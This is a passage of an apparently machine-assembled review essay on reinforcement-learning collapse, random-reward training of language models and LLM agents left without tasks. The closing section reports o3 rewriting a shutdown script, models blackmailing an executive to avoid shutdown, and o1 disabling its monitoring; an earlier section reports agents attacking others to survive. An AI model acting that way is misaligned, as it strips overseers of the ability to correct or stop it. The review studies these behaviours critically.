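Some agents have the opposite problem. Their preferred actions keep changing without making them any better. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn action values and measured how often the action with the highest estimated value changes. In a typical DQN agent playing Atari games, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. They asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

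Most of this churn doesn't improve the agent. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped rising. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, late changes occurred mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference, such as when the ball was still high up.

Schaul and colleagues think churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update affects many states. Replacing most of the network with a linear model greatly reduced churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the values and changes in the policy amplify each other, and that reducing both improves learning.

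Churn can help agents explore. DQN normally takes a random action now and then, but in many games it learned well without doing so because its preferred actions changed so often. When it also had to act on an older copy of its network that was updated only occasionally, performance often collapsed completely.

Under a constant reward in episodes of fixed length, an agent loses no reward when its preferences change. How often they change, called churn, should depend on how noisy the updates are. A reward of random noise keeps disturbing the estimates, while a reward of zero barely moves them once they have settled. In two runs of the road-crossing game Freeway, scores fell to zero and churn was much lower than in a third run that played well, which fits the prediction for zero reward. Across 15 games, however, Schaul and colleagues found no property, including how often rewards occur, that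 clearly predicted the amount of churn.

### What collapsed agents visibly do

In *DrM*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed description of behaviour. They trained simulated robots from camera images and counted a unit as inactive if its average output was no more than a small fraction of its layer's average. Early in training, a one-legged robot whose network had many inactive units hardly moved. As the share of inactive units fell during the first million frames, the robot began to crawl, then stood up, and finally hopped. Its reward stayed minimal throughout this period, so the reward curve would not have shown whether the robot was moving.

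Xu and colleagues describe the share of inactive units as a measure of an agent's activity that doesn't depend on its reward. Their observations don't fully support this, because the robots were learning from an informative reward. They didn't train a robot on a reward of zero to see whether its units would still become active and whether it would still get up.

Dohare and colleagues' ant failed differently. An episode ends early if the ant jumps too high instead of moving forwards, so an ant that failed every time was probably throwing itself about rather than standing still. It had also lost the ability to keep an episode going, which is hard to reconcile with any general tendency to survive.

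Moalla and colleagues describe their agents' behavior only through action probabilities. Lyle and colleagues, Juliani and Ash, and Schaul and colleagues mainly report scores and measurements of the network. A score of zero in Freeway means the player never got across the road, but it might have stood still, moved back and forth, or kept turning round. So we can't tell from most of the research on collapse whether damaged agents tend to freeze or wander.

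### Was the reward to blame?

Much of the evidence suggests that a lack of information in the reward wasn't the cause. The ant's policy collapsed even though its reward at each step reflected how far it had moved. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in image recognition, where there is no reward. They trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, such as telling cats from houses, with a correct label for every training image. The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

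Collapse can also make reward rarer, because an agent that stops playing well earns fewer points. In most of Moalla and colleagues' environments, the critic's features deteriorated only after the policy had begun to fail. The correlation Lyle and colleagues found between low scores and low feature rank across difficult Atari games therefore doesn't show which came first.

An uninformative reward probably does contribute to collapse in games like Montezuma's Revenge. Lyle and colleagues trained one DQN variant to also predict the future totals of several randomly generated signals. These signals were much like randomly drawn reward functions that the agent predicted but didn't pursue. They contained no information about how to score, yet this variant had a higher feature rank and scored more than the others. The network evidently benefited from predicting varied signals, even though they were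 useless for the game. In games with frequent rewards, the extra task could interfere with learning.

### What the remedies restore

Most remedies either keep the weights near their starting values or reset part of the network. Juliani and Ash tested many of these remedies on their mazes. *Forager* (2026), a test environment for agents that must keep learning as tasks change, provides a more recent comparison. The table combines their results with those of the studies above.

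| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalise weights for moving away from their initial values | Reduced the loss under all three kinds of change (Juliani and Ash); prevented it completely in PPO (*Forager*) |
| Shrink all weights and add a little noise | Reduced the loss under all three kinds of change (Juliani and Ash); largely prevented it in PPO (*Forager*) |
| Replace the final layer with new random weights | Failed under all three kinds of change (Juliani and Ash) |
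| Limit how fast the inputs to the last hidden layer change | Prevented collapse in Phoenix and another game (Moalla and colleagues) |
| Keep the network able to reproduce outputs it had at the start | Raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but slowed learning in some other games (Lyle and colleagues) |

Results conflict for normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dohare and colleagues found that it made loss of plasticity worse. In Juliani and Ash's mazes, one form of it restored performance on the training mazes, but when the pixels were shuffled, it did worse on unseen mazes than no remedy. Adding a penalty for moving away from the initial weights solved both problems.

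Better features sometimes do restore purposeful behaviour. The clearest example is Lyle and colleagues' DQN agent in Montezuma's Revenge, which explored only by taking occasional random actions and never scored. With their remedy, it eventually did better than Rainbow, a stronger version of DQN that explores in a more sophisticated way. An agent that acts at random rarely leaves the first room of this game, so the improved agent must have learned something useful from the few rewards it found. Adding random features to the network didn't have this effect, so the remedy evidently worked by changing how the whole network learned.

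Grieco and colleagues tested a restored policy on a real robot arm. They first trained the policy in simulation to reach targets, then locked the arm's first joint and continued training. Resetting σ once let the arm solve the new task within 100 iterations. On 50 real-world targets, it scored 0.045 on average, where a perfect reach scores 0.1. Policies trained with small entropy bonuses, or none, scored about −0.01. They tested only one trained policy per method on the real arm, so the narrow statistical margins they report apply to those policies rather than to the methods in general.

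Movement alone is weaker evidence of recovery. Xu and colleagues' remedy periodically replaces the weights partly with new random ones, and adds more random noise to the actions when many units are inactive. All 76 of their training runs succeeded, but some of the early movement must come directly from the added noise. Dohare and colleagues found that another remedy, a penalty on large weights, kept the ant learning but made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour.

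These tests all gave the recovered agent a reward it could learn from. If the reward were zero and the critic accurate, the remedy would determine what the agent does. A penalty on all weights would gradually make every action equally likely, so an agent choosing among buttons would wander. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights would bring back the untrained policy, whether that was a random walk or lying on the floor.

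## Language models trained on random rewards

Before a language model receives any rewards, it has already learned from text how to write stories, proofs and computer programs. Training it on random rewards can change how often it does each of these. In some experiments, such training has raised a model's maths scores almost as much as training on correct rewards, and researchers disagree about why.

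### How GRPO turns coin tosses into updates

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and coin tosses give two of them a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

1. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
3. The two lucky answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. The other six have (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.
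4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes each token of the two lucky answers more likely and each token of the others less likely.

The update would have been the same if those two answers had been the only correct ones. But a fair coin is equally likely to reward the other six instead. Each of the six would then have an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two −1.73, which reverses the update. The average update is therefore zero, and the policy drifts as in the earlier two-action example.

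If all eight answers score the same, the rewards produce no update. When each reward is a fair coin toss, this happens in 1 in 128 groups (2 × (1/2)⁸). It is much more common with real rewards on very easy or very hard questions. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight answers right in about 66% of groups, and one that is right 2% of the time gets all eight wrong in about 85%. The weights may still move a little after such a group, because many training programs carry over momentum from earlier updates.

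Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare rewards a large weight. If only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about +2.65, even if rewards almost never occur in training overall.

### Higher maths scores from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

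| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward carries no information. The others depend on what the model wrote, and rewarding a wrong answer can still reinforce reasoning that is mostly right.

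The team also varied the probability of a reward. At 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At 0, where every answer received the same reward, nothing changed. The zero-probability case directly tests a constant reward in language-model training, and the result matches the formula's prediction.

Random rewards did not generally help other families of models. Llama and OLMo models hardly improved or got worse. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began to improve only after 100 training steps and gained just 4.9 points on a second benchmark.

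Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%.

To test whether the code caused the improvement, the researchers made untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

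| Model | Answers with code normally | Normal score | Score when made to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

An opening sentence that prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason in code raised its score by 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards. The same sentence hurt models that were bad at reasoning in code. Reasoning in code therefore probably explains much of the gain from random rewards, but not all of it. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing code, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still did. They suggest that training also reduced bad habits such as repetition.

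### Low starting scores and lucky seeds

A model's score can also rise because the first measurement was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, were lower than official or standardised results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) identifies one possible cause. The official chat template, which marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins, substantially lowers the scores of the untrained Qwen models. Training could then raise the score just by adapting the model to the template.

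Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. Even meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised its starting score. A fair comparison would use the same good prompt before and after training. A low starting score can't explain every result, though, because random rewards also changed how often the model wrote code.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms and found no consistent gain. The model's performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient closely, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) and made it worse with another.

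Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to shortcuts that PPO and GRPO use, namely clipping and the rescaling of rewards. According to Chen and colleagues, they also attribute the gains to the way researchers evaluated the models. In a simpler test, Oertell and colleagues had each algorithm choose between two equally good options. GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, while the basic policy gradient did not.

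Clipping is a more plausible source of bias than rescaling. Rescaling changes the size of the advantages, but they still average zero for every answer when rewards are random.

### Does clipping favour likely answers?

GRPO limits probability changes by clipping, as PPO does. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.06 or fall to 0.04 before its sample stops having an effect. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts only decreases in this token's probability. If coin-toss rewards push the probability up and down equally often, it should tend to rise.

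Clipping would explain how an empty reward strengthens existing habits. It has an effect only if the program makes several updates from the same batch of answers, since the probabilities haven't changed before the first update. Shao and colleagues could therefore remove its effect by deleting the rule, using the whole batch in one update, or collecting smaller batches. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping but produced no reliable gain in 650 steps without it, although scores in some runs with other seeds rose or fell by chance. In their February 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

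Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and training questions and found almost the reverse. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is less convincing than the experiment because a steady bias adds up over many updates, while noise cancels out on average. If the noise is 17 times as large as the bias, their accumulated effects become equal after about 17², or 289, updates, so even a small bias could matter in a long run.

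The experiment is harder to dismiss, and later results support it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues describe runs that never reached the clipping limit. Of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four answers, five gained more than 10 points. So clipping may make gains more or less likely in some settings, but models can improve without it.

### Entropy can fall without any improvement

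Clipping does affect policy entropy. With an informative reward, the change in entropy after a small update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(answer), A)

where Cov is the covariance and A is the advantage. If the model's most likely answers also tend to be correct, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The model becomes more certain of answers it already preferred. With random rewards, the covariance is zero on average, so any systematic change must come from smaller effects or from clipping.

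Chen and colleagues calculated the next-largest effect. For a policy that chooses between two options, entropy falls on average when the more likely option's probability is below about 0.82 and rises when it is above. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy rose without clipping and steadily fell with it, so clipping made the model more certain even though the rewards carried no information.

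However, lower entropy did not reliably raise scores; the team saw improvement both in runs where entropy rose and in runs where it fell. When they trained the same model on harder questions from past AIME mathematics competitions, its score fluctuated over 20 passes through the questions without improving much.

Clipping can also keep training stable. Without it, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates became enormous and its performance collapsed.

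### Remembered answers

A model can also do better on a benchmark by recalling answers it saw in its original training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a comparable Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%.

The obvious test is to use new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces a program that generates new arithmetic questions. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME questions, which were written after the models' training data ended. Rewards that didn't depend on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points there, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions.

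Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this kind of recall inside the network. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The team used models trained with rewards for wrong answers, so this result is only indirect evidence about rewards assigned by coin toss.

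They then tried to find where in the model the recall happened. Copying the trained model's internal signals into the original model suggested that layers 18 to 20 were important. To test this, they restored parts of those layers to their original weights and ran the model on MATH-500 questions it had apparently learned to answer through recall. Its score fell from 98% to 86%. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that they treated as free of leaked answers.

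The original model scored 78% on these MATH-500 questions, even though the team had selected questions it previously got wrong. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from chance or different test settings.

In a more selective test, the team weakened certain signals only when a detector indicated that the model was about to recall an answer. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench. The result is good evidence that recall contributes to the gains, but the other 109 answers on MATH-500 remained correct. The small gains on LiveMathBench came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out existing abilities.

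### Do strong models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose a group contains G answers, of which n are correct. If only the correct answers earned rewards, their rewards minus the group mean would add up to n(G − n)/G. Under coin tosses, this sum is zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall "damage". Its mean and variance are

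mean = n(G − n)/G, variance = n(G − n)/(4G)

In a group of 16 answers with 8 correct, the mean damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, the mean falls to 1.75 and the variance to about 0.44. There are also fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. This could explain why training was smoother for models that started with higher scores.

It is less clear why those language models should improve. On average, a coin-toss reward doesn't favor correct answers, however many there are. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a group with 2 correct answers has the same mean damage and variance as a group with 14. The mathematical model is better at explaining how much training fluctuates than why scores rise.

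The experiments fit the proposal better. The stronger Llama model from the stability test improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math model did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that recall can't be the whole explanation. Their Llama result is weak evidence for this, because they report signs that both the original version of that Llama model and its teacher model were trained on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* also finds that surprising results of this kind depend on whether a model can already solve the task in several attempts.

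### Two models, the same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment that separates a model's ability to learn from the quality of the answers it writes. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish copies from throughout its training. The earlier version was saved at the end of general training, which used mostly web text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more maths and other selected material.

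Each version wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The team then trained both versions on each set of answers with the same random rewards. They ran every combination 16 times and tested the models on 200 other problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
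| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Trained on the later model's answers, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average and the later model gained 13.7. The same right and wrong answers were rewarded in both cases, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Neither can clipping, which the training code didn't use, or recall of benchmark answers, since the test problems were new. Something about the later model made it respond differently to the same updates.

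The size of this difference is uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the planned tests on the direction of the change was statistically significant, but one test on the amount of change, regardless of direction, was significant.

The scoring method matters even more. Models sometimes made up another question after answering the first, and the main scoring program could pick up the wrong number from the extra text. When the team ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier model's starting score was 41.5%, compared with 14.5% for the later model. After training on the later model's answers, the earlier model fell to 21.2% on average, while the later one rose to 39.3%. By this measure, random rewards substantially harmed the earlier model, even though its main score improved slightly.

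### Questions made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the training questions need to make sense. They took a version of OLMo-2 from the end of its additional training and trained it on questions made of random tokens. In one set-up, the prompt also included an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. In another, the whole prompt was random. In both set-ups, they tested the model on real arithmetic problems, on which it scored 20.5% before this training.

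| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same questions with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Questions from other subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
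| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The first four set-ups all included the maths instruction, and with it a model trained on meaningless questions could reach 68.5%. No run without the instruction exceeded 23% at any test. Scores in those runs stayed level even though the model kept changing. By a rough measure, its weights moved slightly further than they did with the instruction.

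A natural explanation is that the instruction leads the model to start writing as if it were solving a maths problem. The random updates then change how it does this, sometimes for the better. If nothing in the prompt suggests maths, the updates mostly affect other behaviour. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets of random tokens also differed slightly. In particular, the set without the instruction contained no digits or words such as "solve".

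The instruction clearly led to larger score changes, but not necessarily to more improvement. Scores changed by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it. Many of these changes were losses, and the average final score was lower with the instruction. There were four large gains with the instruction and none without it, but that difference could easily be chance.

Two other models showed a similar contrast. With the instruction, four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than 10 points, and one reached 91.5%. One of eight Llama runs reached 64%, but the Llama average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. Without the instruction, no run of either model gained more than 10 points.

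### Reachability, and the problem with the best run

Mao and colleagues use such experiments to measure what they call a model's reachability, the highest average score it can attain with a given set of training methods and a fixed amount of training. If the methods never use the correct answers, any improvement must come from abilities the model already has or can develop from the questions and its own writing. The average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on the improvement such methods can achieve.

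Tests of correct and random rewards on 37 checkpoints from OLMo-2's original training found three stages. Early on, neither kind of reward helped much. By the end of general training, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3. Shortly after the additional training began, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. But across the 12 checkpoints from the additional training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and it was above 10 points in only three.

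The definition uses the average because the best of many runs is misleading. In the random-token experiment, the best run gained 48 points, but the median run ended at 13.5%, 7 points below where it started. Even if only one run in eight gains more than 10 points, a researcher who tries eight seeds has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one such gain. Choosing that run also requires the correct answers, which the training did not require.

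Picking the best test result within a run causes the same problem. One model trained on questions from other subjects scored 86% after 300 steps but only 22.5% at the end, after 500. Of 96 runs across the 12 later versions of OLMo-2, 35 scored at least 50% in some test during the run, but only 15 finished with a score that high. All 15 fell below 50% when the scoring program accepted only answers in the requested format.

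These experiments show that random rewards can bring out habits a model already has, such as writing code, recalling an answer, or working through arithmetic in a way the scoring program can read. The rewards change the model without favoring useful habits, and whether its score rises depends on the starting model, the prompt, the algorithm and luck. *Checking the Checkers* treats the exact cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

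### When correct rewards give way to coin tosses

A smaller experiment by Mao and colleagues comes close to the missing test in which an informative reward stops partway through training. They trained OLMo-2 on correct rewards for 50 steps and then on rewards decided by coin toss for another 450. The five runs ended at 90.5%, 62%, 54%, 3% and 1%.

The two runs that failed had first learned the task, scoring 90.5% and 78.5% at step 100, before random updates destroyed what they had learned. In a comparison group, the first 50 steps rewarded wrong answers instead, and no run exceeded 27.5%. Five runs per group are too few to estimate how often an ability survives, but they show that a learned skill can survive hundreds of random updates in one run and be lost in another.

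### What maths scores can't tell us

The studies above measured accuracy on maths, coding and simple lookup questions, along with entropy and features such as the use of code. None measured inaction or power-seeking. A model that scores 1% might be writing nothing, repeating itself, reasoning badly or giving correct answers in the wrong format. For example, the run that reached 86.5% after training on questions from other subjects scored zero under the strict format rule.

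Maths questions also give a model no way to keep its options open, because its answer ends the episode and there is no shutdown to avoid or resource to gather. A higher or lower score is therefore no evidence that the model is driven to stay active or has given up.

A suitable test would give copies of a model a longer task in which they could act, wait or stop, both before and after training with rewards set by coin tosses. It would compare how often they took null actions and how often they kept useful options available. If random rewards mainly disturb existing habits, the results should vary with the starting model and the prompt, and separate training runs from the same model could end up at opposite extremes.

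## Language-model agents given no task

Giving a trained language model no instruction is different from training it without a reward. Observations of models without a task can only show the effects of their earlier training.

Another complication is that a researcher has to tell a language model in words that it has no task, and both the wording and the tools provided suggest things to do.

### Eighteen runs of ten cycles

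Szeider ran each model three times in a loop of ten cycles. In every cycle, the model could save and read notes or write to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. The model's final response in each cycle became a private note to itself at the start of the next. The table shows the results for each model.

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
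| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the seven project runs, o3 worked on how ants find routes by following scent. It proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a simulation. It could not run the code, so it traced through the program step by step and found four bugs.

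Gemini ran one of the four self-experiments. It predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability, but it read its notes about itself instead. It then revised the experiment to predict only the kind of action it would take.

In one philosophical run, Opus started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It then moved on to theories of consciousness and ended with the thought that its conversation with the operator meant more because it was finite.

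All 18 agents found something to do and did it. None stayed idle, acted aimlessly, asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after the session ended, so none very clearly showed inaction, wandering or option-keeping.

### What the set-up invited

Szeider's prompt makes it much less surprising that the agents stayed active. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", with the instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore". At the end of each cycle, a template prompted the model to reflect and plan. A model that did nothing would have disobeyed these instructions, so the agents did have a task, though a very loose one. They also could not stop, because the program started a new cycle after every response.

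The lack of power-seeking is weak evidence for a similar reason. The agents had only notes and messages, with no money to collect, no other computer to move to and no off switch to disable. They could have asked the operator for better tools without losing anything, and none did, which is mildly informative.

The operator's answers probably shaped some of the runs too. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. Gemini then picked emergence as its first topic. Opus reached its conclusion about finite conversations after the operator mentioned being mortal.

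Three runs are also too few to show that a model's behaviour is fixed. A model that philosophised in half of its runs would do so in all three runs one time in eight. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at 0.2 or lower in every run. Repeated runs from the same prompt tend to start out alike at such low temperatures, though Grok still showed three different patterns at a temperature of 0.

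### A folder of records and no instructions

Kozachek and Srivastava got nearly the opposite result, and most of their agents produced nothing. Their ten models were mostly smaller or older than Szeider's. Their prompts, such as "You have no assigned task", put less pressure on the agent to be active, although one asked it to explore. The agents could list, read and write files, run restricted Python code, or end the run with a "finish" action.

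Without a set task, the models produced something in 18.7% of runs, though they were capable of more. When asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Having real work at hand made little difference, since the rate without a task was 16.0% in an almost empty folder.

Models varied very widely around these averages. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything without a task, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of runs, though much of its output was trivial. In one typical run, Llama spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. It also created four empty directories and wrote the same sort of filler file three times. Anyone counting files would class this run as productive, though it looks like wandering.

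Some of the apparent inaction may have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to contact anyone. An office assistant who found a folder of budget proposals and no instructions might reasonably wait too. The rate was only 1.2% when the folder was almost empty, so the lack of a task alone doesn't explain why the models asked for instructions.

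How often a model asked for instructions also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. In 60% of runs of the education scenario with the original prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction. With two rewordings that kept the same meaning, it did so in 0% and 100% of runs. Each rewording had only ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The closest thing to option-seeking in this study was what Kozachek and Srivastava call boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment. Most of it was reasoning about Python modules that the researchers had blocked. Boundary probing averaged 0.87 turns per run in the almost empty folder and 0.34 when there were records to read. In a small follow-up in the almost empty folder, rewording the prompt cut one model's rate from around three turns per run to almost none. A general drive for more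 options would be unlikely to depend so much on phrasing.

### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the accompanying safety report, describes conversations between two copies of the model that opened with prompts like "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or blank messages, a pattern Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" state. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments at Anthropic, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* how startling it was that basically all of the conversations followed this course.

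Each copy had a friendly partner and nothing to do except reply, so any slight lean towards warmth or philosophy could grow as each effusive message prompted a more effusive answer. This mechanism is a guess, but another of Anthropic's results fits it. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material appeared, and showed no sign of a preference for continuing for its own sake.

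Forced conversation can't be the only cause, however. Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role.

Anthropic also ran a test that treated activity and inaction more equally. It offered Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some of the tasks were "Do nothing" or something similar. About 90% of the tasks with a positive or ambiguous impact ranked above these, while 87.2% of the harmful ones ranked below. So the model usually preferred doing a task to doing nothing, unless the task was harmful.

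Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) repeats the conversations with several generations of models, 200 times for each. The habits changed a good deal from one generation to the next:

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations often ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
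| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation (55%) |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. All the generations showed what Anthropic calls "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns. After that the models either tried to say goodbye or repeated themselves.

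The agents could keep themselves occupied for longer when a user kept prompting them. Anthropic had users repeatedly send Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model usually settled on some entertainment, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or "hi".

### A world with food and death

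*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) makes the strongest claim for a survival drive in models given no task. Masumori and Ikegami put models on a grid without telling them to survive. Staying still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2, and a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy is removed. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

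In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival instincts, though some models protect themselves and others protect the group.

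The description of the world explains much of this behaviour. The agents read that they would "die" if their energy ran out, and that they could "attack and kill" others to get more. Every turn, they also saw their energy, their age in "steps survived" and a list of their descendants. Anyone who has read a survival story or played a strategy game would take these details as cues to stay alive and multiply. Milder words for killing led to similar behaviour, but the description still included death, food and offspring. Reproduction, which the paper calls spontaneous, was one of the few actions available to the agents.

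Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a hint that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, since the model attacked less when told it was in a game. It seems at least as likely that the added sentence led the model to complete a different kind of story. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

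A better control would keep the same rules and numbers but call the energy "tokens" and describe removal without mentioning dying. If the agents still fought over tokens, the case for a survival drive would be much stronger.

### Why shutdown tests answer a different question

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews three well-known experiments in which models resisted shutdown. In all three, the agent had a task to finish, so the results don't show how agents behave without one.

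- Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told explicitly to allow the shutdown.
- Anthropic gave models a business task and access to a fictional company's email. Several of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down, after the researchers had removed other ways of achieving the goal.
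- Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its overseers wanted something else. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests, and in less than 1% without the strong wording.

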